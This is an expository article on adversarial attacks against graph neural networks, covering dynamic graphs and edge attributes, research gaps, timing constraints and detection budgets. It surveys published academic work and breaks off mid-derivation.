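# Adversarial attacks on dynamic graphs and on graphs with edge attributes

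## Graphs, graph neural networks and how they are attacked

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a payment network, for example, the nodes are accounts and the edges are payments. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that represents each node as a short list of numbers, which it computes by combining information from the node's neighbors. Engineers use GNNs to detect fraud and fake news and to design drugs. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a deliberate change to the graph, sometimes as small as one false edge, that makes the model's predictions wrong.

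Research on these attacks began in 2018 with graphs that never change and that carry data only on their nodes, such as citation networks of scientific papers. But graphs of payments, messages and road traffic change by the hour, and much of their important data, such as the amount of a payment or the travel time on a road, belongs to edges.

### Nodes, edges and time

Take four accounts, A, B, C and D, and three payments between them.

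| Time | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | A | B | $900 |
| Monday 15:00 | B | C | $800 |
| Tuesday 11:00 | D | C | $20 |

Without the times, this is a static graph, meaning its nodes and edges are fixed. Its edges are A–B, B–C and C–D. Data attached to a node is a node attribute, which here is the account's age: 6 years for A, 1 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D. Data attached to an edge, such as the amount, is an edge attribute. The simplest case in the survey by Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, is a weight, which is a single number per edge. An edge attribute can also be a sign (trust or distrust), a relation type (payment or refund) or a vector of measurements.

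Sun and colleagues call a graph dynamic if any of its nodes, edges or attributes changes over time. *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs* (Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) describes two common ways to store such a graph. A snapshot sequence is a series of whole graphs, one per time step. For example, Monday's graph has the edges A–B and B–C, and Tuesday's has only C–D. An event stream is a list of timestamped interactions, like the table above. Papers call these discrete-time and continuous-time dynamic graphs, respectively, and often use "dynamic" and "temporal" interchangeably, as *Representation Integrity in Temporal Graph Learning Methods* (2025) notes. Snapshots can omit timing information that an event stream keeps. Monday's snapshot does not record that $900 reached B six hours before $800 left it, which a money-laundering investigator would want to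 know.

### One step of message passing

Most GNNs share one basic operation. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models were versions of it. Each node $v$ holds a state $h_v$, which starts out as its attributes. In one step, the node collects a message from every neighbor, adds the messages up and computes a new state:

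$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w), \qquad h_v' = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbors of $v$, and $M$ and $U$ are functions, usually with learned parameters. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a popular early GNN, uses simple versions of both. Each message is the neighbor's state divided by $\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, where $d$ is a node's number of edges plus one, because every node also sends itself a message. The model multiplies the sum of these messages by a learned weight matrix $W$ and, in its hidden layers, sets negative values to zero.

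With the account ages as states and $W = 1$, B's new state is $6/\sqrt{6} + 1/3 + 4/3$, or about 4.1. If an attacker adds a false payment between B and D, B's state rises to 4.4. A's contribution to it falls from 2.4 to 2.1, although nothing about A has changed, because the new edge changes the weights of all B's other edges. After a second step, B's state also depends on its neighbors' neighbors, so an attacker can alter a prediction about B without changing B or its edges.

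When edges have attributes, the message becomes $M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw})$, where $e_{vw}$ is the attribute of the edge between $v$ and $w$. Suppose the message is the neighbor's state times the payment in hundreds of dollars. The messages to B then sum to $9 \times 6 + 8 \times 4 = 86$. If an attacker cuts A's payment from $900 to $100 without removing any edges, the sum falls to 38.

How much this matters depends on the message function. Gilmer and colleagues point out a flaw in one 2015 model for molecules, which joined the neighbor's state and the edge's attribute and then summed each separately. In the payment network, B would receive the pair (10, 17), where 10 is the total age and 17 is the total amount. If the two amounts were swapped, B would receive the same pair, so the result of that step doesn't show which account sent or received the larger sum.

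### How temporal GNNs carry information forward

A temporal GNN also uses the order or times of interactions, and it must store information from earlier data. Three designs recur in the attack literature, differing in where they store this information. All three rely on recurrent networks, which take their own previous output as part of their next input.

*EvolveGCN* (Pareja, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2019) applies a GCN to each snapshot and uses a recurrent network to compute a new weight matrix $W_t$ each time. In the -H version, $W_t = \mathrm{GRU}(H_t, W_{t-1})$, where $H_t$ holds the node representations at time $t$. In the -O version, $W_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(W_{t-1})$, which uses no node data. GRU and LSTM are both standard recurrent units. The equations imply that the two versions respond differently to an attack after training. In the -H version, a false payment in Monday's snapshot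 can change Tuesday's weights, which apply to every account. In the -O version, it can change only Monday's output, because the weights no longer depend on the graphs.

GC-LSTM keeps the information in the nodes. In this model, which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2018) describe in *GC-LSTM*, every node has a hidden state $h$ and a longer-lived cell state $c$. At each snapshot the model first mixes both states with those of nearby nodes, then updates the cell state:

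$$c_t = f_t \odot \mathrm{GC}(c_{t-1}) + i_t \odot \bar{c}_t$$

GC is a graph convolution over the previous snapshot, $\bar{c}_t$ is new information from the current one, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old information is kept and how much new information is added. The model takes ten snapshots and outputs a probability for every possible link in the eleventh, so a false edge in any of the ten can affect the prediction. The original tests used small networks of 113 to 274 nodes.

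The Temporal Graph Network (TGN) of Rossi and colleagues works on event streams and gives each node a memory, a vector $s_i$ that starts at zero. When nodes $i$ and $j$ interact at time $t$, the memory of $i$ becomes

$$s_i(t) = \mathrm{mem}\big(\mathrm{msg}(s_i(t^-),\, s_j(t^-),\, \Delta t,\, e_{ij}),\; s_i(t^-)\big)$$

where $t^-$ means "just before $t$", $\Delta t$ is the time since the node's previous event and $e_{ij}$ is the edge attribute. The memory of $j$ changes in the same way. So A's $900 payment rewrites the stored vectors of both A and B. To make a prediction, TGN usually combines a node's memory with those of its recent partners, which keeps a long-inactive account from having a badly outdated representation.

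TGN keeps updating these memories after training, so a false payment to a deployed model affects them until later events remove its influence. TGN also processes events in batches. One variant keeps only the latest message per node from each batch, so a well-timed false payment would displace a genuine one. The design is old but still in use. *TTGBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, includes TGN as a baseline, along with JODIE and TGAT, which Rossi and colleagues describe as special cases of TGN (TGAT is roughly TGN without the memory).

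### Two tasks and two scores

In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node, for example whether account B is fraudulent. In link prediction, it predicts whether two nodes share an edge or will share one, for example whether B will pay C. Work on static graphs mostly uses node classification. Work on dynamic graphs more often uses link prediction, partly because good node labels are scarce. Pareja and colleagues found only one public dynamic dataset for node classification, a Bitcoin network of 203,769 transactions, some of them labelled licit or illicit. Five years later, *Towards Ideal Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2024) still described the labels in two popular datasets as poor and biased. Link prediction doesn't need such labels, because predictions can be checked against the edges that appear later in the data.

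Two scores for link prediction come up again and again.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random true link above a random false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For example, if two true links score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true link scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75.

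Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high the true partner ranks in lists of candidates. It is the average, over all the lists, of one divided by the true partner's rank. If the true partner ranks first, second and fourth in three lists, the MRR is $(1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3$, or about 0.58.

AUC and MRR can differ widely for the same model. If a model always ranks the true recipient fifth among 100 candidates, its AUC is 0.96 and its MRR is 0.2. Huang, Poursafaei and colleagues (2023) chose MRR for this reason in *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs*. They also objected to the common practice of testing each true link against a single random false one, which is usually easy to rule out. Their benchmark uses many false links per true one and, where possible, draws half of them from pairs that interacted in the past but not at the time being tested.

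The choice of false links affects how to read an attack result. Random guessing gives an MRR of 0.75 against one false candidate but 0.09 against 49, so MRRs from different papers are hard to compare. The unattacked score also matters, because an attack can do little further damage to a model that already performs poorly. On *TTGBench*'s food data, for example, TGN had an AUC of only 0.46 before any attack when false links were drawn from past pairs in the benchmark's inductive setting, which tests on nodes absent from training.

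### The attack as an optimization problem

The attacker can act before or after training. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, as when the false payment reaches a fraud detector the bank has already built. A poisoning attack changes the data before training, so that the model learns from the false payment. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and its gradients, which show how a change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees neither, and often trains a surrogate model as a stand-in. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) add a gray-box class for attackers who cannot see the parameters but do have the training labels.

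One formula covers nearly all of this. Up to notation, it appears in both surveys and in the chapter by Günnemann in *Graph Neural Networks*:

$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(G')\big)$$

$G$ is the original graph, $\hat{G}$ the altered one and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. $\Phi(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker may produce. The attacker solves the outer level by picking the permitted graph that maximizes $L_{\text{atk}}$, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The victim solves the inner level by training the model as usual on $G'$. In a poisoning attack $G' = \hat{G}$, so the victim retrains the model on the altered graph. In an evasion attack $G' = G$, so the parameters stay fixed and the attacker only has to solve the outer level.

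The definition of $\Phi(G)$ normally includes a budget, which limits the number of changes. If $A$ is the table of edges and $X$ the table of node attributes, a typical budget is $\|\hat{A} - A\|_0 + \|\hat{X} - X\|_0 \le \Delta$, where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. Many attacks add an unnoticeability constraint, meant to keep the altered graph looking normal.

Finding an optimal poisoning attack takes a lot of computation. An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker can't adjust it gradually like a pixel in an image, and testing each candidate graph requires training the model again. The four-account network has six pairs of accounts and hence 64 possible undirected graphs, few enough to check one by one. A citation network of 2,810 papers has almost four million pairs, and there are about $8 \times 10^{30}$ ways to flip five of them.

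### Nettack, the well-studied case

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) got around this problem with Nettack, the first attack on GNNs for node classification and still a standard reference point. Nettack targets a single node, such as a paper in a citation network whose subject the GNN should predict. The attacker can add or delete citation links and add or remove words in a paper's attributes. A direct attack makes these changes at the target itself, while an influencer attack makes them only at other nodes.

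Nettack first trains a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without its nonlinear step, which reduces to a product of matrices. It then scores every permitted single change by how far the change pushes the surrogate towards a wrong class, makes the highest-scoring one, and repeats until the budget runs out. The surrogate's parameters stay fixed throughout, so the attack never solves the inner problem. In the poisoning tests, the researchers retrained the real model on the altered graph.

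The budget in the main experiments was the target's number of edges plus two. Two further rules were meant to make the changes hard to notice. Under the degree rule, a statistical test had to find almost no difference between the distributions of edges per node before and after the attack. The feature rule allowed a new word only if it commonly appeared alongside words the paper already had. Nettack chose words like "probabilistic" under this rule, but without it added "david" to papers on neural networks, where the word had never occurred.

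On Cora-ML, the network of 2,810 papers, a GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly before the attack and 1% after a direct attack and retraining. Adding random links from the target to papers on other subjects left 61% correct, so most of the drop came from Nettack's choice of changes, though a budget of this size is clearly harmful even when the links are random. The influencer attack, which works through five neighbors of the target, left 67% correct. The same altered graphs also reduced the accuracy of the Column Network, a model of a different design, from 84% to 17%.

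Under this budget, an attacker could make five changes to the links of a paper that has only three, which is hardly a small change. However, Günnemann also shows evasion attacks with a budget of half the target's number of links, and these still changed the prediction for almost every target.

The next step was to attack a whole graph at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) addressed the two-level problem directly by computing how each change to the graph would affect the model after training. Günnemann reports that altering 5% of the edges this way lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. The poisoned models also performed badly on the clean graph, so the damage was in the learned weights.

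The unnoticeability rules have held up less well than the attack itself. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested four existing measures, two of them based on degree distributions, and found that they barely change until the graph is severely damaged. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a defender would miss the attack. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) also cautions that a real adversary may not be able to change arbitrary edges. For example, a fraudster can send a payment from an account they control but can't delete one between two strangers.

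Nettack's edges are also binary, with no amounts or dates. Its rules compare degree counts and word pairs, so they don't apply to a payment that is $50 too large or a day too late. A small change is harder to define when the graph changes over time, because alterations that are slight on any one day can add up to a large one over a month. Günnemann's chapter lists temporal graphs and knowledge graphs, whose edges have relation types, among the kinds of data that attack research had not yet investigated.

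## What surveys and paper counts show about the gap

By 2020, most research on attacking graphs used the same two small citation networks. Sun and colleagues have revised their survey since 2018, and the 2022 version, whose newest references are from 2020, lists the studies that used each dataset. It lists 42 that used Citeseer, a network of 3,327 scientific papers. Of these, 36 also used Cora, a network of 2,708 papers, and the other six used Cora-ML, the variant of Cora from the Nettack experiments. The survey's overview covers 77 attack and defense studies, so about 55% of them tested on Citeseer and a version of Cora.

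The same survey cites only one attack on a dynamic graph, *Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction* (2019), which rewires edges to mislead a model that predicts links. The survey names two studies from 2019 as the first on knowledge graphs, whose edges are facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Zhang, Zheng and colleagues poisoned a knowledge graph by adding and deleting facts, and Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh measured how sensitive link predictions are to altered facts. One further study, on Android malware, used a graph with several types of nodes and edges, which brings the total to four out of 77. Sun and colleagues remark that defenses, too, had "hardly considered" dynamic graphs, even though network data often come with timestamps.

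The survey's section on types of graphs says that most attack studies concern dynamic graphs, but the survey's own tables contradict this. "Dynamic" may be a slip for "static", or the authors may have meant that real social networks change, even though the attack studies use a fixed snapshot of them. In either case, the sentence is not evidence that the gap was small.

Günnemann reached a similar view in 2022 by classifying attacks instead of datasets. His chapter lists edges, nodes, node attributes and training labels as the things attackers had changed so far. The list does not include edge times or edge attributes. He adds that researchers had thoroughly investigated only a few of the many possible scenarios, and he therefore calls for work on temporal and knowledge graphs.

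### Newer surveys and benchmarks

General studies of robustness have changed little since then. In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested eight GNNs against three attacks and derived eleven guidelines for designing robust models. They used three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed) and Amazon Photo, a network of products. For future work they suggest evasion attacks, backdoor attacks (which plant a hidden trigger in the training data) and better metrics, but they mention neither dynamic graphs nor edge attributes.

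The largest recent benchmark has the same limits. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, compared seven attacks in about 453,000 training runs on six datasets, again including Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. They define a graph by its nodes, edges and node attributes. They criticize an older benchmark for leaving out targeted attacks, poisoning, and the difference between graphs whose neighboring nodes tend to be alike and graphs whose neighboring nodes tend to differ, but they don't list time or edge attributes among the omissions. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, from June 2026, also illustrates its section on robustness with static-graph methods, including Pro-GNN, a defense that learns a cleaned-up graph together with the model.

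Surveys of dynamic graphs can also overlook attacks. *Dynamic Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning* (2026), a survey of graphs that change over time and have several types of nodes and edges, lists the computation required, generalization to new data and interpretability as critical challenges, but not robustness to attack. A reader who starts with the literature on either graph attacks or dynamic graphs could easily conclude that attacks on dynamic graphs don't exist.

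They do exist, and there are more of them every year. None of these surveys counts them by year, but newer attack papers cite their predecessors, so it is possible to put together a partial list. It ends with three recent attacks:

- *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025) attacks temporal GNNs.
- *LoReTTA* (2025) poisons event streams.
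- *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (2026) has a different target. It corrupts statistics about a changing graph that a data collector computes from reports to which users have added noise for privacy.

| Year | Attack | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Time-aware gradient attack | Link prediction on a dynamic graph |
| 2022 | AdverSparse | Spatial-temporal GNNs, such as traffic models |
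| 2023 | TD-PGD | Models of snapshot sequences |
| 2023 | Adversarial danger identification | Models of dynamic graphs |
| 2024 | T-SPEAR | Models of event streams |
| 2025 | *Strategic High-Impact Assaults* | Temporal GNNs |
| 2025 | *LoReTTA* | Models of event streams |
| 2026 | *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* | Statistics of a dynamic graph |

The true number is certainly higher than eight. The 2026 paper, for example, also cites the attacks Dyn-PGD and GDA, and one by Dai and colleagues. Some of these may be methods from the table under another name, so such counts are rough.

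The claim that almost nobody attacks dynamic graphs is therefore out of date. It is harder to tell whether these attacks now make up a larger share of the field, because research on static graphs has grown too and nobody has published a matching count for 2025 or 2026. In November 2025, *LoReTTA* still described attacks on event streams as less explored than attacks on static graphs. That is probably right, although researchers introducing a new attack have a reason to call the field unexplored.

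The same exercise yields few studies for edge attributes. The survey by Sun and colleagues lists the two knowledge-graph studies and the malware study, all from 2019. The review of earlier attacks by Wu and colleagues, which extends to 2024, adds none. Later work on relation types and signs exists, but in separate literatures that general studies of GNN robustness seldom cite.

### Many papers, less knowledge

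Counts like these measure attention to a topic and are a poor guide to how much researchers know about it. The results of Ngo and colleagues suggest that researchers learned less from 42 studies on Citeseer than one would expect from so many.

When the attacker could make one change per target, Nettack caused a GCN to misclassify 29.6% of the targets on Cora, a popular static dataset, and a simpler gradient method called FGA caused it to misclassify 27.9%. On Squirrel, another static network, in which neighbors tend to have different labels, the rates were 1.9% for Nettack and 62.4% for FGA. Since the ranking on Cora did not hold on another static network, there is little reason to expect it to hold on a payment stream.

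The choice of target nodes also affects how successful attacks appear. Most earlier studies copied Nettack's selection of 40 nodes, which ignores how many edges a node has. When Ngo and colleagues deliberately included the best-connected nodes, attacks on undefended models succeeded against only 5% to 28% of them. They argue that this weakness in the attacks went unnoticed because Cora and similar graphs have few edges per node.

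A paper count also can't show whether temporal GNNs are easier or harder to attack than static ones, because there could be few published attacks in either case.

### Why researchers stayed with static graphs

The five proposed explanations for the gap are shared benchmarks, software, the computation needed for training, harder optimization and the lack of an agreed measure of a small change. None of the works above asked researchers why they chose the graphs they did, so the evidence for all five is indirect.

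Published work partly supports benchmarks as an explanation for the gap. *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (2025), which reviewed over 100 studies, reports that "most benchmarks are static" and that this limits the testing of dynamic models. The survey covers intrusion and fraud detection, so applying its point to adversarial attacks is an inference, but the dataset counts support it. Showing that a new attack beats Nettack requires results on graphs where Nettack has results. A shortage of dynamic data is a weaker explanation, since the 2019 attack was tested on three dynamic networks. However, node labels for such networks were scarce, and the standard attacks were built for node classification.

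There is some evidence for the software explanation, though nobody states it outright. The survey by Sun and colleagues lists 26 entries of open-source code for attacks and defenses on graphs, and eight of them link to a single library, DeepRobust. None of the entries belongs to the dynamic-graph attack or to the two knowledge-graph studies. Ngo and colleagues were still reusing code from DeepRobust in 2026, along with a second library, GreatX. A researcher comparing attacks on Cora could download most of them, while one working on message logs would have had to write the baselines first. The causation could also run the other way, since libraries contain what people already work on.

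The amount of computation required is another plausible explanation for the gap, though it is also an inference. The poisoning protocol of Ngo and colleagues uses 5 splits of the data, 3 runs per split and 50 target nodes, which comes to 750 retrained models for each combination of attack, victim, dataset and budget. Even on a static graph, a citation network of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit, and one of those was a deliberately naive baseline. Temporal models must also process a history in order. *Dynamic Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning* describes the computation its models need as prohibitive for very large graphs, but this concerns ordinary training, and no source here measures how much more computation an attack on a temporal model needs.

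Authors state the last two explanations most clearly, though mostly about graphs in general. Günnemann names both the discrete optimization and the difficulty of comparing graphs. Unlike with images, people can't check by eye whether two graphs are nearly the same, and one natural measure, the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into the other, is very hard to compute. Sun and colleagues found no clear discussion of how to set the attacker's budget. For dynamic graphs, they propose basing the limit on how much the graph normally changes over time.

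But these two obstacles also exist on static graphs, and they did not stop researchers there, who just counted changed edges. They can explain the gap only if they are worse on dynamic graphs, and to some extent they are. If the attacker can choose among ten snapshots for each of five edge flips, the number of possible attacks grows by a factor of $10^5$. *LoReTTA* names two further difficulties: changes must be coordinated over time, and the memory of temporal models can dilute an isolated change.

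Shared benchmarks and software look like the better explanations, because static graphs differ from the other kinds in both. Timing also explains some of the gap in the 2020 count. TGN appeared only that year, so a survey ending in 2020 could hardly include attacks on it. Timing doesn't explain the gap for edge attributes, since Gilmer and colleagues had included them in the general message-passing formula in 2017.

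### Is the gap partly a matter of labels?

These counts may be too low, because a search for "dynamic graph" or "edge attribute" will miss relevant work described only as "traffic forecasting" or "recommendation". An attack on a traffic model changes data on a dynamic graph, and an attack on a recommender system usually involves ratings, which are effectively edge attributes.

The objection has some merit. AdverSparse describes the models it attacks as "spatial-temporal" networks. One defense that Wu and colleagues cite, TrustGuard, is a model that evaluates trust between users and accounts for how that trust changes. Judging by that description, it involves both time and edge data, though its name and purpose don't suggest either.

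The strict count was four of the 77 studies in the survey by Sun and colleagues: one on a dynamic graph, two on knowledge graphs and one on malware. A generous count would add three studies of recommender systems, one of fake reviews on Yelp, and a defense that has "multi-relational" in its title and is also one of the 42 studies that used Citeseer. That would bring the total to nine, or 12%. Relying on labels therefore left out more than half of the relevant work, but even the generous total is far below the 55% that used Citeseer.

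The share of this research that general surveys miss may well have grown since 2020, especially for edge attributes, as separate literatures on knowledge graphs, signed networks and traffic have developed. The gap is probably wider in those surveys than in the research itself, so an engineer who relies on them could miss existing tests of a model like theirs.

Five of the nine recounted studies contain attacks, but the survey's table lists none of them as changing the value or time of an existing edge, and relabeling the studies can't fix that. A fraudster makes this kind of change by splitting a payment differently or sending it a day later. According to the table, the dynamic-graph attack rewires edges, the knowledge-graph attack adds or deletes facts, the attack on fake-review detectors adds or deletes edges, the recommender attack adds nodes and edges, and the malware study adds nodes.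 The attacker does choose the value of a fake rating, but that rating is a new edge.

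## What an attack must respect when the graph changes over time

In a dynamic graph, delaying a payment by a day can be an attack on its own, because the delay can change which accounts the payment affects. The same delay would leave the edge in a static graph unchanged.

A graph that changes over time is also harder to attack. The attacker must choose when to act as well as where, often before the later edges exist, and later data can dilute the effect of an early change. An attack that makes the graph change much faster than usual is easy to spot.

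### Time-respecting paths

Information can pass between nodes only along a sequence of contacts whose times never decrease. The survey *Temporal Networks* (2011) calls such a sequence a time-respecting path. For example, a path from $u$ to $w$ through $v$ needs contact between $u$ and $v$ at some time $t_1$ and between $v$ and $w$ at a time $t_2 \ge t_1$.

In the four-account network, A paid B on Monday at 09:00, B paid C at 15:00, and D paid C on Tuesday at 11:00. TGN updates the memories of both parties to a payment, so information can travel against the direction of the money. Information about A can therefore reach D through B and C, but information about D cannot reach A because D's only payment comes last.

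If an attacker delays A's payment until 16:00, after B has paid C, the trace from A stops at B. The accounts, amounts and daily snapshots don't change, so the delay can mislead only a model that uses timing within the day.

*Higher-Order Aggregate Networks in the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2015) points out that whether a path exists also depends on when it starts. A false payment to A on Sunday could influence a prediction about D. By noon on Monday, A has no later payments to carry the information on, so the same payment could not influence the prediction unless the attacker added more edges.

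An attacker who ignores when contacts occur can therefore waste effort. *Graph Metrics for Temporal Networks* (2013) gives an example in which the static graph has several paths from node 1 to node 5 but the time-ordered graph has none. Node 1 could reach node 5 only through nodes 2 and 4, but it contacts both of them only after their contact with node 5. An attacker looking only at the static graph might add a false edge at node 1 to influence node 5, but the edge would have no effect on node 5.

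That work requires the times to increase strictly, which suits snapshot models less well. Two edges in the same snapshot share a time, so the strict definition does not chain them, even though a two-layer GNN passes information along both.

*Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* treats time-respecting paths as a constraint on the attacker, whose changes must be causally consistent to avoid easy detection. This is hard to make sense of for edges without content, since adding a false edge to a stream still leaves a valid stream. The order of edges mainly limits what a change can affect. When edges carry content, order also limits which changes look plausible. For example, a false payment looks implausible if the account has not yet received the money it pays out.

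### Early changes fade, late ones have little time to spread

An early change can pass through more updates before the prediction, but each update can also weaken it. Budi and Amagasa (2026), in *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs*, tried to build this into an attack on snapshot sequences. Part of their weight for changes at snapshot $t$ of $T$ is

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{T-t}{T}\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

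The fraction is the share of the sequence still to come, and the exponential is supposed to represent fading. Both factors favor early snapshots, but the exponential should favor later ones, because an early change has more updates in which to fade.

The weights biased the search but did not restrict where it could place changes. On Radoslaw, a network of emails among 167 people at a manufacturing company, 49% of the changes ended up in early snapshots and 23% in late ones. On Reddit, a network of links between 35,000 forums, 17% were early and 70% late, and about half of all changes fell in a single snapshot, the 18th of 20. The weights may explain part of the concentration in early snapshots on Radoslaw, but the Reddit result is more informative because it went against them. No fixed rule, such as always targeting early snapshots, would have suited both networks.

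The fading of an attack's effect is easier to see in event streams. In *MemFreezing*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three attacks designed for static graphs against temporal GNNs, then let the graph continue to evolve. With TGN on a dataset of Wikipedia edits, the strongest of the three cut accuracy from 93% to 77% at the moment of the attack, but accuracy was back at 93% 25 time steps later. The later figure averages all predictions since the start of the test, so a brief drop barely shows in it. Still, if the steps contain similar numbers of predictions, an average within one point of the clean accuracy means that the total loss was less than two steps at the initial 16-point drop.

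The damage fades because each new event mixes new information into a node's memory. For example, if each event preserves 80% of the old content, about 11% of a disturbance remains after ten events. Dai and colleagues tried to prevent this by setting the memories of 100 nodes so that incoming messages would change them as little as possible, but the memories still changed considerably. Their attack instead alters groups of neighboring nodes that keep each other's memories stable, and its damage grew over time.

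In models such as GC-LSTM, which carry node states from one snapshot to the next, a change to one snapshot can also affect later ones. *LoReTTA* makes the stronger claim that a change in a snapshot sequence influences only the snapshot in which it occurs, which is wrong for these models.

### The online setting

Most attacks on dynamic graphs are offline, meaning that the attacker sees the whole sequence of snapshots before changing any of it. *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models* (Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) defines an online setting that adds two conditions: the attacker must alter snapshot $t$ without knowing any later one, and cannot revise the alteration afterwards.

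Another difficulty for the online attacker is that it aims to make the model wrong at the final step $T$ but can't compute that error at an earlier step $t$. Sharma and colleagues use the model's error at the current step as a substitute. They justify this by writing the final loss as a sum of losses for the individual steps, assuming a standard loss function and a model that reads the snapshots in order. This substitute can still be misleading, because a false edge that causes an error at one step may not cause one at step $T$.

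Dai and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier attacks. By the time an attacker has watched the whole graph evolve and worked out the best moments to act, those moments have passed. In their threat model, the attacker knows the graph, the model's parameters and the node memories only up to the time of the attack.

Attacks on event streams often assume that the attacker can see much more of the data. T-SPEAR poisons a stream by adding false edges before training. *Spear and Shield* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2024), which introduces T-SPEAR, lets the attacker see the entire dataset, including the interactions later used for testing. *LoReTTA* restricts the attacker to the training data, but that record is already complete, so the attacker can choose any moment in it to attack.

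How realistic it is for an attack to add past events to a graph depends on what the attacker can alter. Someone with access to a stored log can insert a payment dated last Monday before the bank trains its model, but a fraudster who can only send payments can't backdate them.

### Keeping the rate of change normal

A budget on the total number of changes does not restrict when they happen. An attacker could make all of them in one step, producing a spike that a simple monitor would catch. Sharma and colleagues therefore tie the limit to how much the real graph is changing. If $A_t$ is the real table of edges at step $t$ and $A'_t$ the altered one, their constraint is

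$$\|A'_t - A_t\| \le \varepsilon\, \|A_t - A_{t-1}\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ counts the entries that differ. The number of alterations at step $t$ may not exceed a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the real changes since step $t-1$. The first snapshot has no predecessor, so it gets a separate limit, $\varepsilon_1$. Sharma and colleagues call this the Temporal Dynamics-Aware Perturbation constraint, and they designed an attack, TD-PGD, to work within it. The 2022 workshop version, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, used the names Time-Aware Perturbation and Dyn-PGD, so Dyn-PGD appears to be an earlier name for TD-PGD and not a separate attack.

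If the attacker leaves a graph's first snapshot unaltered and the graph then changes by 100, 40, 200 and 60 edges over four steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows 10, 4, 20 and 6 alterations at those steps, or 40 in total. With only a limit of 40 on the total, the attacker could make all 40 alterations at the second step, equal to the number of real changes there.

A monitor that compares each snapshot with the previous one would detect more changes than the alterations alone, because a false edge that appears in one snapshot and is gone from the next counts as two changes. The table shows the most changes such a monitor could detect.

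| Step | Real changes | Alterations allowed | Most visible changes under the constraint | Most visible changes with all 40 alterations at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 54 | 80 |
| 3 | 200 | 20 | 224 | 240 |
| 4 | 60 | 6 | 86 | 60 |
| Average | 100 | 10 | 118.5 | 120 |

At step 2, the constraint limits the increase in the number of changes to 35%, while the plain budget lets that number double. But the number at step 4 can still rise by 43%, because the 20 false edges from the busy third step may all disappear at once. The attacker could lower the count from 86 to 74 by keeping six of them and adding no others. It can't keep more than six, because the constraint counts every difference from the real snapshot, including false edges left over from earlier steps. If nothing real changed in a step, the attacker would have to remove every false edge.

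A live attacker also can't know the allowance in advance. Tuesday's allowance depends on how many real changes occur that day, so a fraudster sending payments during the day would have to estimate that number or wait until late in the evening.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sharma and colleagues prove a theorem about the average rate of change. Let $\bar d_t$ be the average number of real changes per step up to time $t$, and $\bar d'_t$ the same average for the altered graph. The theorem states that

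$$|1 - 2\varepsilon|\, \bar d_t \;\le\; \bar d'_t \;\le\; 2\varepsilon\, \bar d_t + \beta_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{2}{t}\sum_{\tau \le t} \|A_\tau\|$$

The upper bound is very loose because the term $\beta_t$ is twice the average number of edges in a snapshot. If the example graph has about 1,000 edges in each snapshot, the bound is $0.2 \times 100 + 2{,}000 = 2{,}020$ changes per step, but even replacing every edge at every step would produce only 2,000. The term is this large because the proof bounds the difference between two snapshots by the sum of their sizes, ignoring the edges they share.

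A much tighter bound follows from the triangle inequality. Write $S_\tau = A'_\tau - A_\tau$ for the alterations at step $\tau$. Then

$$A'_\tau - A'_{\tau-1} = (A_\tau - A_{\tau-1}) + S_\tau - S_{\tau-1}$$

and so, with $d_\tau$ and $d'_\tau$ for the real and visible changes at step $\tau$,

$$d'_\tau \le d_\tau + \|S_\tau\| + \|S_{\tau-1}\|$$

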